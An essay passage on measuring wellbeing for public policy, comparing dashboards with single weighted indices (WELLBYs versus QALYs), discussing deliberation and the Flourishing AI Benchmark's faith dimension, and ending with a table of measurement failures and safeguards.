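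The main objection to a dashboard is that it hides the weights. In the choice between counselling and surgery, counselling led by 430 WELLBYs and surgery by 10 QALYs. If the health authority looks only at those two rows and picks surgery, it is acting as if one QALY were worth at least 43 WELLBYs, about six times HM Treasury's rate, even if it never discusses a rate. Dashboards also make it easy to select flattering figures. With 20 indicators and no real change, about ten will rise by chance, and a minister can report only those.

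Defenders reply that a single number hides disagreement. Burone and Decancq (2026), in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, show that this disagreement can exist even within one person. Suppose Farid earns £30,000, is ill, and can say only that he would give up between £8,000 and £15,000 a year to be healthy. His equivalent income is between £15,000 and £22,000, while Eva's is £20,000, so his preferences don't settle which of them is worse off. Any procedure that produces a complete ranking has to settle it some other way, which Burone and Decancq call an unavoidable normative choice.

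Both sides are right about what the other's approach hides, and a government can satisfy both by publishing the separate indicators and stating which option wins under which weights. The health authority would report that surgery wins only if a QALY is worth more than 43 WELLBYs, and people could argue about that figure. This also leaves room for views like that of O'Connor, an economist at Luxembourg's national statistics institute, who considers subjective wellbeing the most important indicator of progress, though not the only one.

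Public deliberation can help to choose the dimensions of wellbeing and set their weights. Alkire's participants in Pakistan, for example, brought up religion. Deliberation is slow, and it works badly where some people can't speak freely or have learned to ask for little. Choosing dimensions locally has a similar appeal. *Religion and spiritual well-being*, which explores the views of university staff in Qatar, notes that societies disagree about what wellbeing consists of.

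The Flourishing AI Benchmark shows how much the choice of dimensions can affect a score. Six of its dimensions come from work by the Harvard researcher Tyler VanderWeele, who regards religious community as a route to flourishing, not one of its main components. Hilliard and colleagues added faith as a seventh. Without it, o3's score would rise from 72 to 78, a change three times as large as the difference between using a geometric mean and a plain average. *Flourishing AI Initiative*, from Gloo, the company behind the benchmark, also describes a version that judges answers from a Christian worldview. In June 2026, none of 36 models scored above 78 on that version, and the average faith score was 50. A church may reasonably want such a measure, and a mosque or a secular charity would want a different one, but a funder couldn't use their separate scores to decide which community needed help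 most.

The table starts from the failure and gives the safeguard that addresses it most directly.

| Failure | Safeguard | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The measure leaves out or underweights part of people's lives | Broader index with regularly updated weights | Respondents may care little about outsiders |
| Nobody thought to measure something | Accounts from the people affected | Some may be unable to speak freely |
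| Gains in one area cancel serious harm in another | Minimum levels for each person | The optimiser cuts everything to the minimum |
| The top option has a hugely inflated score | Quantiliser | Inflated scores may fill the whole top fraction |
| Staff falsify or game the target | Separate measure collected by an independent body | Both measures may share an error |
| People's standards change | Fixed imaginary cases and retrospective questions | The change may be good or bad for them |
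| Someone manipulates what people want | Separate check on the options open to them | Manipulation may leave those options intact |
| People disagree about what matters | Dashboard with published weights, and deliberation | Officials may highlight the figures that suit them |
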